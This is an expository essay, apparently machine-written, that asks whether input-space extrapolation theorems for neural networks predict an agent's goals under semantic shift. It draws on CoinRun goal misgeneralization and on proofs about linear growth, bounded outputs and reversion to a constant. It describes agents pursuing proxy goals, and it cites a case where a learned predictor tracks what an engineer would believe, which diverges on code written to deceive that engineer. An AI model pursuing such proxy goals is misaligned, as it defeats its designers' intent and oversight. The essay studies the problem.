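# Whether input-space extrapolation theorems say anything about learned goals under semantic shift

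## The question and the concepts it needs

An extrapolation theorem for neural networks is a mathematical result about a trained network's outputs on inputs unlike its training data. Many are input-space theorems, meaning that their conditions refer to the raw numbers that enter the network, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. People who worry about the goals of AI agents, however, want to know what an agent will pursue when the situations it meets differ in meaning from those in training, which can happen even when the raw numbers barely change. The question is whether an input-space theorem supports any conclusion about an agent's goals under this kind of semantic shift.

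In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, an arcade-style video game whose levels are generated by a program. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Its only input is the pixels of the screen, and its only reward is ten points for reaching the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then placed the coin at a random accessible spot, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

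Suppose we had a theorem about this network before the test. It might set an upper limit on the network's outputs for every possible grid of pixel values, or describe the trend in those outputs as the pixels grow ever brighter. What could we have predicted from it about the network's behavior when the coin was moved? A training screen and a test screen may differ only in a small patch of pixels. The patch matters because of what it depicts. Once the coin is away from the wall, "go right" and "get the coin" no longer require the same moves.

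### Reward, policy and goal

CoinRun agents learn by reinforcement learning. After each move the game returns a number, the reward, and training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. The resulting policy is a rule that takes an observation (here the current screen) and returns an action, or a probability for each action. The intended goal is what the designers want the policy to do, which here is to reach the coin. A proxy goal is a different goal that leads to nearly the same behaviour in training but not elsewhere, such as reaching the right-hand end. A policy with either goal collects the same ten points in training, so the reward does not distinguish between them. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, for instance because they depend on simpler features.

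Goal misgeneralization happens when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. Langosco and colleagues took the term from a 2022 paper by Shah and colleagues. In a capability failure, the agent stops acting competently towards any goal and, for example, dies or gets stuck. Langosco and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization might be more dangerous, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent one only causes accidents.

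### Networks and the edge of their training data

A neural network is a function built from layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable weights, adds a constant vector, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result. A ReLU unit uses max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf explain in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) that a network of such units with a linear last layer is piecewise linear. This means that the input space divides into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region the output is a matrix times the input plus a constant. Some of these regions are unbounded. If an input is multiplied by larger and larger factors, it eventually enters an unbounded region and stays there, and from then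 on the output changes linearly with the factor. This structure lets mathematicians analyze how the network behaves on inputs arbitrarily far from the data.

The training support is the set of inputs that the training distribution can produce. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, give the exact definition, in which a point belongs to the support if every open neighbourhood of it has positive probability. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, define extrapolation as prediction on inputs outside the support, and extrapolation error as a model's expected loss on those inputs.

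A rival definition of extrapolation uses the convex hull of the data, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every training example. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that on any dataset with more than about a hundred dimensions, new samples almost surely fall outside the hull. By that definition, even a new CoinRun level with the coin in its usual place requires extrapolation. The support definition is more useful for questions about goals because it separates that level from one where the coin has been moved.

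Outside the support of the training distribution, training data alone do not determine the right answer. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) describes the problem as ill-posed unless one assumes some relation between the training data and the new inputs. The assumption can be about either the function the network is supposed to learn or the training process. *Into the danger zone* (2026) assumes very smooth target functions and derives guarantees that depend on the test distribution only through its support. Analyses based on the training process usually use kernel regression.

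Kernel regression predicts the value at a new input x* by comparing x* with every training input through a fixed similarity function Θ, the kernel. If X stands for the training inputs and Y for their target values, the prediction is

f(x*) = Θ(x*, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Y.

The first factor lists the similarity of x* to each training input, and the inverse matrix corrects for training inputs that resemble one another. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output at x and x′ with respect to the weights. Roughly, two inputs are similar if the same small change to the weights would move the output at both. In a real network, this kernel changes during training. In the limit of infinite width, it stays constant, and the fully trained network's output, averaged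 over random starting weights, equals the formula above.

Xu and colleagues informally list three conditions that put a network in the kernel regime: infinite width, random starting weights with a certain scaling, and gradient descent in infinitesimal steps. The kernel is constant in this regime, which is convenient but rules out feature learning, the change in a network's internal description of its inputs during training.

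We can write that internal description as the representation φ(x), the network's activations at any layer we choose, and call the remaining layers the readout h, so that f(x) = h(φ(x)). *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) splits networks this way to track how φ(x) changes as images become noisier or more rotated. The readout receives the image only through φ(x), so if two screens yield the same representation, the policy has to treat them alike, even if they depict different things.

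### Situation and rendering

An observation is x = g(s, c), where the function g produces the screen image from a situation s and a rendering c. The situation is the layout of the level and the positions of the agent, the enemies and the coin. The rendering is everything that affects how the screen looks but not which action is right, such as the backdrop or the overall brightness. The policy is h(φ(x)).

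Deployment can change s alone, as when the coin is moved, or c alone. Ziomek and colleagues give the example of a network that sets a robot arm's voltages from camera images and then receives images with pixels brighter than any in training. If only the lighting is different, only c has changed, and the worry is that the network will output extreme voltages.

*Learning Task-relevant Representations for Generalization via Characteristic Functions of Reward Sequence Distributions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses the same decomposition with different notation. It also assumes that each observation determines one situation and one rendering, and that the rendering varies independently of the situation. Independence is convenient but can easily fail. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of the game *Sonic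 the Hedgehog*, in which reward grows as the character moves horizontally through the level. The agents relied heavily on the scoreboard and timer, which advance with progress. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still trained to the target reward of 5,000. When the researchers blacked out the scoreboard during training, mean reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between runs was 40. So c may carry information about s in training even though it has no bearing on the right action, and a policy can come to depend on it.

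Some papers call c the "context", but the word has two uses. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses it for peripheral parameters that an agent does not need for its decisions, which matches c. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the context determines everything about a task, including the reward, except the available actions, so it also includes much of s. The boundary between s and c also depends on the task. For example, a coin's colour belongs to c if every coin gives reward, but to s if only yellow coins do.

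### The senses of "semantic shift"

From here on, "semantic shift" means a change in s, that is, in which objects, relations or tasks the inputs represent, regardless of how much the raw values change. The literature also uses the phrase in other ways, some of which don't cover the moved coin.

Research on detecting unfamiliar inputs mostly uses "semantic shift" to mean the appearance of new classes. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) requires that the training and test labels do not overlap. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) adds that a model should make no prediction on such inputs. The moved coin is not a semantic shift in this sense, because the new levels contain no new kind of object and the designers want the agent to fetch the coin rather than abstain. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek et al., 2025) gives a broader formal definition, any change in the relation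 between input and correct output, but its leading example is again a new class, a fox shown to a classifier for dogs and cats. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) also includes cases where the definition of an existing label changes.

In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) draw the distinction closest to the s and c notation. They divide an image's attributes into semantic ones, which determine its category, and covariate ones, which can vary without changing the category. They acknowledge that there is "no uniquely optimal framing" of the subject. The division needs adjusting for an agent. A coin's position doesn't affect its category, so a classifier's designer would treat position as covariate, but the position determines where the agent should go.

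*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) treats semantic shift as a change in the distribution of images' low-frequency components, roughly what survives heavy blurring. This can be computed from the pixels, but it ties meaning to coarse visual structure. A small coin might vanish in the blur while a change of lighting over the whole screen would remain. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) treat shift as a matter of degree. They compare asking when an image becomes unfamiliar to asking how many grains one can take from a heap before it stops being a heap, and they measure semantic and stylistic distance separately, using the features of a model that matches images with text. Semantic shifts in the sense of a changed s also vary in degree, since the coin may lie one step from the wall or at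 the other side of the level.

Covariate shift is a change in how often inputs occur while the correct output for each input stays the same. A covariate shift can also be a semantic shift. If the correct output for a screen is the best move towards the coin, then moving the coin at test time causes both. The shift is covariate because the rule "head for the coin" holds in both training and test, and semantic because the situations are new.

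Chen and Xia state in a lemma that the training distribution fixes the probabilities of outputs given inputs only where it puts probability. On test inputs outside the training support, those conditional probabilities are arbitrary, and so is the usual measure of how far they have changed, which compares training and test outputs at the same input. Chen and Xia propose a measure that stays well defined because it compares the outputs at a test input with those at training inputs, mostly nearby ones. They study prediction error and do not discuss goals, but the lemma applies readily to CoinRun. The training levels do not settle whether the right response to a coin in the middle of a level is to take it or to run past it, and the designers know the answer only from what they wanted the agent to do.

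### The links from a theorem to a goal

An argument from an input-space theorem to a claim about an agent's goal has four links, and it needs all of them.

1. The shift must take the input outside the training support, in the way that the theorem requires. A screen that shows the coin away from the wall is outside, since training never produces one. A theorem may demand more. The main result of Hein and colleagues concerns inputs multiplied by ever larger factors, and they point out that it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values stay between 0 and 1.

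2. The theorem's assumptions must fit the trained network. Xu and colleagues prove their result on distant inputs for two-layer ReLU networks in the kernel regime with squared loss. The CoinRun agents learned from reward, by a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization. One can also try to apply a theorem to the representation instead of the pixels, and Chen and Xia state their own framework for both. The assumptions then have to hold for φ(x) and the readout.

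3. The theorem must pin the output down tightly enough to matter. A policy chooses between actions by comparing their scores, and a common ceiling on the scores leaves their order open. A more specific candidate is the optimal constant solution, the single output that would minimize training loss if the network ignored its input. For a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, it is the frequency of each label in the training data. Kang and colleagues observed that outputs often drift towards this constant as inputs become less like the training data, though they also found exceptions.

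4. The output must reveal a goal. One step to the right is what an agent would do if it sought the coin, the end of the level or the wall. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) has a parallel case, an agent that learns to predict whether computer code is correct. Even if every training label is right, the agent may learn to predict correct labels or to predict the labels that a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, and they part ways on code written to deceive the engineer. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, turn the difficulty into a forecasting problem: given an agent's training history, predict which of two objects it will go to in mazes unlike those it trained on. To answer that from a theorem, one would need outputs for whole runs through many mazes, because a preference between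 objects shows up only in where the agent ends up.

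## What the theorems prove about distant inputs

Far from its training data, a network's output may grow linearly, stay bounded, or revert to a constant. Researchers have proved versions of all three results, which are compatible because they concern different networks and different ways of being far from the data. For example, multiplying an image's pixel values by a thousand and replacing the image with noise of the same overall brightness both take the input outside the training support, but a trained network may respond to the two changes in opposite ways.

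### Linear growth

Hein and colleagues consider a ReLU classifier that gives each class k a score f_k(x) and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, so that the probability of class k is proportional to exp(f_k(x)). Once an input x, multiplied by a growing factor α, has reached its final unbounded region, every score has the form

f_k(αx) = α·s_k + a_k

with a fixed slope s_k and a fixed constant a_k. The class with the largest slope pulls ahead of the others by an ever larger margin, and its probability tends to 1. With two classes, equal constants and slopes of 0.3 and 0.1, that probability is 88% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 50. The classifier becomes certain about inputs that resemble nothing in its training data. This holds for any training method, and fails only if classes tie for the largest slope.

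The argument leaves open how far out the last region begins. A network with one input and two ReLU units shows why. Take

f(x) = 2·relu(x) − relu(x − 1).

Below x = 0 both units are off and f(x) = 0. Between 0 and 1 only one unit is on, and f(x) = 2x, so the slope is 2. Above 1 both are on, and f(x) = 2x − (x − 1) = x + 1, so the slope stays at 1 however large x gets.

The networks 2·relu(x) − relu(x − 1) and 2·relu(x) − relu(x − 1,000,000) have identical outputs on every training input if those inputs all lie between −1 and 1. Both have three linear regions, but the first reaches its final slope at x = 1 and the second only at x = 1,000,000. The number of regions therefore can't determine the rate of convergence, which has to come from what training does.

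Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues supplies such a rate for two-layer ReLU networks with squared loss in the kernel regime. Pick a direction v and compare the outputs at the points tv and (t + h)v, which lie on the same ray from the origin. As t grows, the slope between them,

[f((t + h)v) − f(tv)] / h,

tends to a constant β_v that depends on the training data and the direction. It comes within ε of that constant once t is of order 1/ε, so ten times the distance buys ten times the precision.

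The rate comes from where the units bend. In the kernel regime, each unit's weights move so little that its bend stays where the random starting weights put it. A unit relu(w₁x + w₂) with standard normal weights bends at x = −w₂/w₁, and the probability that this point lies beyond t on the positive side is arctan(1/t)/π. That is 25% at t = 1, about 3.2% at t = 10 and 0.32% at t = 100. Training determines how much each unit contributes, but these contributions are bounded for a given dataset, so the few units that bend beyond t can change the slope by at most a constant times 1/t. Xu and colleagues also account for units that switch between the two points being compared. Their effect can be as large as t, but their share falls like 1/t², so the product also falls like 1/t. A bend at a million is therefore possible in this regime, but bends that far out can change the slope very little.

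The rate applies to the slope, not the output. Slope errors of size 1/t add up to a logarithmic error in the output, so the theorem alone would allow the output to drift slowly away from any single straight line.

In practice, predictions outside the training range are very close to linear. Xu and colleagues trained networks with various depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes, and fitted straight lines to their predictions in that region. The coefficient of determination R², which is 1 when a line accounts for all the variation, was always above 0.99, and the straight part often began close to the training data. This is evidence that the theorem's conclusion also holds for deeper networks of finite width, which the proof does not cover.

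R² here measures how straight the network's output is, not how accurate it is. The same networks failed on a quadratic target, a sum of cosines and a sum of square roots, none of which is linear along rays. With suitable training settings, they did learn the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which bends at zero but is linear along rays from the origin. In one dimension, for example, a ReLU network that has learned x² between −3 and 3 has a slope of about 6 at x = 3, so beyond that point its output is roughly 6x − 9. At x = 6 this is 27 instead of 36, and at x = 30 it is 171 instead of 900.

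### When the straight line is the right answer

Linear continuation can be exactly right if the target is linear. Xu and colleagues prove this in Lemma 1 for a training set that contains d mutually perpendicular inputs and their negatives, where d is the input dimension. Under the assumptions of Theorem 1, the trained network then equals the target everywhere, so these 2d examples are enough.

The case of one input dimension shows why negative training examples matter. With the constant terms left out, as in the proof, each ReLU unit is active only for positive inputs or only for negative inputs, so the network has one slope to the right of zero and a separate slope to the left. Training on x = 1 sets the right-hand slope. Without a negative example, nothing pushes the left-hand slope away from zero, so the network outputs 0 for every negative input even though the target is a straight line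 through the origin. Adding x = −1 to the training set corrects the left-hand slope.

Theorem 2 replaces the hand-picked examples with a condition on the training distribution, whose support must contain a connected set that meets every ray from the origin, as a cube around the origin does. The network's output at any input then converges in probability to the linear target as the number of examples grows. When Xu and colleagues held one input dimension constant or restricted some dimensions to a single sign, the extrapolation error became much larger. They connect the condition with spurious correlations, such as camels that appear only in deserts. Raw images can never satisfy the condition because pixel values are never negative, so the negative direction along every axis is missing.

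Some successes on nonlinear problems have the same explanation. A graph neural network processes the nodes and edges of a graph, with small feedforward networks as components. Suppose it has to find the largest number of neighbours that any node has. If the architecture adds up values across nodes, one of the components has to approximate a maximum, which it cannot do far from the training data. Designers who already know the structure of the task can supply the correct extrapolation by building the maximum into the architecture, so that the learned parts only have to be linear. Xu and colleagues prove that this lets a simplified one-layer network extrapolate correctly, and their experiments with larger networks support the result.

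### Other activation functions

Theorem 1 is about ReLU networks, and many current networks use other activation functions. Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolate well when the activation resembles the target function. Networks with tanh units could extrapolate tanh, given a wide enough training range, but not other functions. With the activation t² and a quadratic target, two-layer networks extrapolated well but four-layer networks did not, because stacking squares produces higher-degree polynomials.

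GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is standard in transformers, multiplies its input x by Φ(x), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained 15 GELU networks with one hidden layer of 4 to 128 units on x² between −3 and 3. Fourteen of them diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit grows linearly to the right and approaches zero to the left.

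The reason is that a network usually contains units that face both ways. Adding a unit to its mirror image gives

xΦ(x) + (−x)Φ(−x) = x·[Φ(x) − Φ(−x)],

and since the bracket tends to 1 on the right and to −1 on the left, the sum behaves like |x|. In one network of 64 units, 34 had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones, and the outer slopes were +5.50 and −5.93. Its outputs at x = 200 and x = −200 were about 1,100 and 1,180, where the target is 40,000. In the fifteenth network every input weight had ended up positive, and its output returned to a constant on the left. This is a small experiment, with one input and one target function, but it is good evidence against reading a network's distant behaviour off a single unit. It also shows that swapping ReLU for GELU does not remove linear growth.

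### Bounded output

Layer normalization can remove the effect of an input's scale. For each input, it subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation. If the input becomes a thousand times larger, the activations and their standard deviation also become roughly a thousand times larger, so the division cancels the factor.

Ziomek and colleagues compare networks with and without this step. They study infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained to convergence on squared loss, and average the output over random starting weights. Their results cover activation functions for which multiplying the input by a positive λ multiplies the output by λⁿ, with n greater than one half. For ReLU, n = 1.

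Theorem 3.1, the negative half of the comparison, states that for any such network without layer normalization, some finite training set leads to an average output with no upper limit. Ziomek and colleagues build this training set from inputs that all have positive inner products with one another, with at least one non-zero label. As a test input moves outwards along a training direction, its kernel values with all the training inputs grow together, and for at least one of these directions their weighted sum does not cancel. The theorem proves only that such training sets exist. If every label is zero, for example, the output is zero everywhere.

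Ziomek and colleagues expect the condition to be rare in very high dimensions, where most pairs of inputs are close to perpendicular. That seems right for data centred on zero but wrong for raw images. Their pixel values are non-negative, so two images have a positive inner product whenever at least one pixel is nonzero in both.

If a network has a layer-norm step anywhere, the kernel value of an input with itself, Θ(x, x), stays below some constant C for every x (Theorem 3.2). The kernel is built from gradients, and gradients that pass back through the layer-norm step are divided by the size of the activations entering it. For distant inputs, Θ(x, x) therefore becomes a ratio whose numerator and denominator grow at the same rate.

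Theorem 3.3 uses this to bound the output from above, and the full derivation is short. Let N be the number of training examples, y the list of their labels, M the largest absolute label, k = Θ(x, X) the list of kernel values between the test input and the training inputs, K = Θ(X, X), and λ the smallest eigenvalue of K, which must be positive. The average output is k·K⁻¹y.

1. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, so |k·K⁻¹y| ≤ ‖k‖·‖K⁻¹y‖.
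2. Multiplying by K⁻¹ stretches a vector by a factor of at most 1/λ, so ‖K⁻¹y‖ ≤ ‖y‖/λ.
3. The vector y has N entries, none larger than M in absolute value, so ‖y‖ ≤ √N·M.
4. A kernel value is itself an inner product of two feature vectors, so Cauchy-Schwarz gives |Θ(x, xᵢ)| ≤ √(Θ(x, x)·Θ(xᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ C, and therefore ‖k‖ ≤ √N·C.

Together these give

|average output at x| ≤ N·C·M/λ.

Nothing on the right depends on x, so the ceiling is the same at any distance.

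Ziomek and colleagues print a different constant, N·√(C·M/λ), which cannot be right in general. With a single training example labeled 4 and C = λ = 1, the trained network has to output 4 at that example, but the printed bound is 2. The bound also scales incorrectly, since doubling every label doubles the output of kernel regression but raises the bound only by a factor of √2. The published proof wrongly takes the square root of M in the length of y, of C in the length of k, and of λ in the effect of K⁻¹.

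A slightly different argument comes close to rescuing the formula. Write Θ(x, x′) = ψ(x)·ψ(x′) for a feature map ψ. The average output is then ψ(x)·u, where u is a fixed vector whose squared length is y·K⁻¹y, which is at most N·M²/λ. Since ψ(x) has length at most √C, we get

|average output at x| ≤ M·√(N·C/λ).

This is no larger than the printed ceiling whenever M ≤ N, so the published formula is valid as long as the largest label does not exceed the number of training examples, as in most datasets. The main conclusion, that a finite ceiling exists, holds either way.

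These ceilings can be very high. With 50,000 examples, labels no larger than 1 and C/λ = 100, the four-step derivation gives a ceiling of 5 million and the feature-map version gives about 2,200. If even two training inputs are nearly identical, λ falls towards zero and the ceiling rises towards infinity. Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is for the worst case and may be loose on typical data.

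The output can also vary a good deal below the ceiling. Ziomek and colleagues show that when the layer-norm step comes directly after the first linear layer, the kernel depends on two inputs only through a quantity close to the cosine of the angle between them. The average output then settles to a limit along any one ray, but different rays can have different limits, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that any of them are sensible.

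### Why training matters to the bound

A finite network that sends everything through a layer-norm step has a trivially bounded output. The normalized vector of m units has length at most √m for any input, and the later layers, whose weights are fixed, map bounded sets to bounded sets. Theorem 3.3 is stronger because its bound depends only on the architecture and the training data, while this one depends on the weights.

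Proposition 3.4 shows that no such ceiling holds for every network that minimizes its training loss. Ziomek and colleagues start with a network that fits the data, has no layer normalization, and can take arbitrarily large values elsewhere. They insert a layer that carries the old activations z, their negatives −z, and two huge constants of opposite sign. The constants dominate the standard deviation, so on the training data normalization amounts to dividing by a nearly fixed number, and the next layer can multiply by that number to recover z. The new network contains a layer-norm step and behaves almost exactly like the old one. Larger constants extend the range over which the two networks nearly match, so no single ceiling covers all the weight settings that fit the data.

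The guarantee therefore depends on gradient descent not reaching one of these contrived solutions when it starts from random weights in the kernel regime. That may be a fair assumption for ordinary training, but it concerns training dynamics, so including layer norm in the architecture is not enough to establish it.

In experiments by Ziomek and colleagues, finite networks behaved as the theory predicts. On one-dimensional sine, linear and quadratic targets, ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 128 units continued the local trend at the edge of the data. Adding one layer-norm step anywhere in the network made the outputs level off quickly. The team also trained networks to predict a structural property of proteins from nine measurements. They trained on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and tested on larger ones, where R² was 0.50 with layer normalization and 0.31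 without it. On held-out small proteins, R² was almost the same, at 0.59 to 0.60 with layer normalization and 0.58 without it. Bounded outputs helped on the larger proteins because the ordinary network made some extreme predictions. Levelling off is wrong for the linear target, however, and Ziomek and colleagues do not claim that layer normalization solves extrapolation.

### Return to a constant

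Kang and colleagues observed that the predictions of networks with high-dimensional inputs drift towards the optimal constant solution. This constant is the average training label for squared error, and the mean and spread of all the training labels for a network that predicts a normal distribution. In the second case, the predicted spread grows as the inputs become less like the training data, whereas it would fall if the outputs were merely shrinking towards zero.

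The experiments used eight training datasets. Seven contain images: CIFAR-10, ImageNet, household objects, one collection of animals, one of inanimate objects, skin lesions, and faces labelled with ages. The eighth contains Amazon reviews. The shifts included blur and noise, sketches in place of photographs, new subtypes of familiar classes, patients from other countries, and reviews by other users. The networks were convolutional networks for images and DistilBERT, a small transformer, for text.

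Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training set. A score of 0.5 means the classifier could not separate the two sets, and 1 means it always could. For images, the classifier used features from a separate pretrained network, so the score does not measure distance in pixels. Across the datasets, higher scores went with predictions closer to the constant.

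Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the measure would score a test set as very unfamiliar if it contained only one easily recognized kind of training example, even if the network handled it perfectly. To amplify the shift in the Amazon data, the team kept only reviews that the model had misclassified. This probably favoured the hypothesis, because models tend to be less confident when they are wrong. The image results don't depend on this selection.

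The proposed mechanism has two parts. First, unfamiliar inputs produce features that overlap less with the directions the next layer's weights respond to. The signal therefore shrinks from layer to layer, most clearly in the later layers, until the output depends mainly on the constant terms. Second, these terms add up to roughly the optimal constant solution. Kang and colleagues checked the second part by computing the network's output with the features at a late layer set to zero, and it closely matched the optimal constant solution for both cross-entropy and squared error. The shrinking also appeared in a larger network trained on ImageNet, and in small networks whether they used batch normalization, layer normalization or neither.

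Theorem 4.1 partly supports the shrinking. It concerns deep ReLU networks without constant terms, trained to separate two classes with an exponential loss and infinitesimal gradient steps, on inputs of length at most 1. If the network is deeper and wider than one that fits the data, training drives its weight matrices towards rank one. A rank-one matrix responds to only one direction in its input. If that direction is (1, 0), the matrix ignores the second coordinate, so (0.1, 5) has the same effect as (0.1, 0).

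According to the theorem, each layer has one such direction, and if the unfamiliar inputs have on average a component of at most ε along it at any one layer, the average size of the final output is at most about a constant times ε plus a remainder. The remainder depends on the depth and on another constant whose size the theorem doesn't specify, so the bound is informative only when the remainder is small. More importantly, the theorem assumes that the overlap is small. Kang and colleagues observe this in their experiments and expect it because training never adjusted the network to these inputs, but they do not prove it. A separate result shows that the constant term in the last layer is proportional to the sum of the labels of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. This approximates the optimal constant only if those examples have about the same mix of labels as the whole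 dataset.

### Using the constant to abstain

If a model's output on unfamiliar inputs is predictable, designers can try to make that output safe. Kang and colleagues tested this with image classifiers that could decline to answer. A correct answer scored +1, a wrong answer −4 and abstaining 0, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds 80%.

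They compared two ways of training. One network learned to predict the reward for each option and picked the highest. For CIFAR-10, with ten equally common classes, the optimal constant for each class is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5,

and for abstaining it is 0. A network that reverts to these constants abstains. The other network was an ordinary classifier that learned to name the best option. Since abstaining is never the best option when the true class is known, it never appears as a training label, and the constant for this network gives it no weight.

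On four datasets, the reward predictor and the ordinary classifier did about equally well on familiar images. As the shift increased, the reward predictor abstained more often and earned increasingly more reward than the classifier, which never abstained. It came fairly close to an oracle whose confidence the researchers had calibrated on the shifted data. Both networks had learned from the same images, and the difference in their behaviour on unfamiliar inputs came from how the designers had set up the training targets.

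### Exceptions

The pattern fails for adversarial inputs, which are altered on purpose to mislead the network. When Kang and colleagues attacked a classifier of handwritten digits, the altered images scored as more unfamiliar than the originals, but the predictions moved away from the constant. The features grew instead of shrinking, possibly because the attack pushes the input towards directions the weights respond to.

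A second exception arose without an attacker, in a network that estimated ages from faces. The network reverted to the constant when Kang and colleagues blurred the images. When they added impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, its features grew and it predicted higher ages. They suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noisy images were unfamiliar but full of the feature that the network used. Kang and colleagues cannot fully explain when reversion happens, and this case suggests that no measure of unfamiliarity alone will explain it.

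### How linear growth and reversion fit together

A network with two inputs can do both. Suppose the training inputs vary only in x₁, evenly between −1 and 1, and the network learns

f(x₁, x₂) = 0.5 + 2·relu(x₁) − 2·relu(−x₁).

At the training input (1, 0) the output is 2.5, and it rises to 20.5 at (10, 0), farther along the same ray. At (0, 1), which has the same length as (1, 0), the output is 0.5, the average label, and it stays there however far we continue in that direction. This constant output agrees with the theorem of Xu and colleagues, since a constant is a straight line with slope zero.

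The outputs of the networks in Theorem 4.1 of Kang and colleagues also grow linearly. The networks have no constant terms, so doubling the input exactly doubles the output. This growth doesn't conflict with the theorem, because the theorem's inputs have length at most 1 and only their direction changes.

Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference to softmax outputs, normalization layers and high-dimensional inputs, and they restrict their own claim about divergence to regression networks without normalization. Of the three, the number of dimensions is the best candidate for the main reason. An image can change in thousands of directions, the weights are insensitive to most of them, and a fixed range of pixel values limits how far the image can move along any ray. Ziomek and colleagues add that in very high dimensions the kernel of a ReLU network is nearly constant for inputs of moderate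 size, and such inputs may make up most of the region outside the training data. Softmax cannot be the main reason because, although it keeps probabilities between 0 and 1, Hein and colleagues show that they can still approach complete certainty, which is usually far from the label frequencies. Normalization cannot be the main reason either, because features also shrank in networks without it.

### The assumptions compared

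| Result | Architecture | Loss | Width | Type of shift | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hein and colleagues | ReLU classifier of any depth | Any | Finite | Input multiplied by a growing factor | Confidence in one class tends to 1, barring ties |
| Xu and colleagues, Theorem 1 | Two-layer ReLU | Squared | Infinite (kernel regime) | Movement along a ray from the origin | Slope settles at rate 1/t |
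| Xu and colleagues, Lemma 1 and Theorem 2 | Two-layer ReLU | Squared | Infinite (kernel regime) | Any, if training covers all directions | Network recovers a linear target |
| Rocha and colleagues, measurement | One hidden layer of GELU units, one input | Regression on x² | 4 to 128 units | Inputs far to either side of the training interval | Divergence on both sides in 14 of 15 networks |
| Ziomek and colleagues, Theorem 3.1 | Fully connected, no layer normalization | Squared | Infinite (kernel regime) | Any | Average output unbounded for some training set |
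| Ziomek and colleagues, Theorems 3.2 and 3.3 | Fully connected, at least one layer-norm step | Squared | Infinite (kernel regime) | Any | Average output bounded for every training set |
| Kang and colleagues, experiments | Convolutional networks and DistilBERT | Cross-entropy, squared, Gaussian | Finite | Corruptions, new styles, new subgroups | Output usually approaches the optimal constant |
| Kang and colleagues, Theorem 4.1 | Deep ReLU without constant terms | Exponential | Finite, larger than some network that fits the data | Inputs of length at most 1 whose features miss one direction | Output is small, up to a remainder |

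## Distance in raw inputs and change in meaning

A 64×64 colour image consists of 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 values, which we can scale to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the image shows a level of a platform game with a coin that is, for illustration, 5 pixels wide and 4 high. Moving the coin changes the 20 pixels it used to cover and the 20 it covers now. These 40 pixels contain 120 values, just under 1% of the image. Inverting the brightness of the original image, by replacing every value x with 1 − x, changes every value that isn't exactly 0.5. The result looks like a photographic negative, but the level is the same, and so are the right moves if reward doesn't depend on colour.

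Moving the coin also changes the image much less than inversion does when the change is measured as Euclidean distance. If each of the 120 values changes by 0.5, the distance for moving the coin is √(120 × 0.25) ≈ 5.5. If the image's 12,288 values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average squared change under inversion, (1 − 2x)², is 1/3, so the distance is √(12,288/3) = 64, almost twelve times as large. Brightening the whole screen by 0.05, which a player might not notice, gives a distance of 0.05 × √12,288 ≈ 5.5, about the same as moving the coin.

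A theorem whose conditions depend only on distance therefore applies equally to moving the coin and to a slight change of lighting. A theorem about particular directions could in principle distinguish the two, but the direction that corresponds to moving the coin differs from level to level, and nothing in the pixel coordinates identifies it.

### Rays that end at the edge of the pixel range

The limits proved by Hein and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues concern inputs that move ever farther along a ray. Images can't do this because their pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. If the brightest value in an image is 0.8, multiplying the image by anything above 1.25 gives values that no screen can show. If any value is already 1, the ray ends at the image itself. The farthest point from the origin is an all-white screen, at a distance of √12,288 ≈ 111. Standardized values are bounded too.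 With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, for example, they run from −2 to 2.

The part of the ray that the limits describe contains no image the agent could receive. Xu and colleagues did find that outputs often became linear close to the training data, and some of that behaviour may appear within the pixel range. But this is an experimental finding that the limits don't imply.

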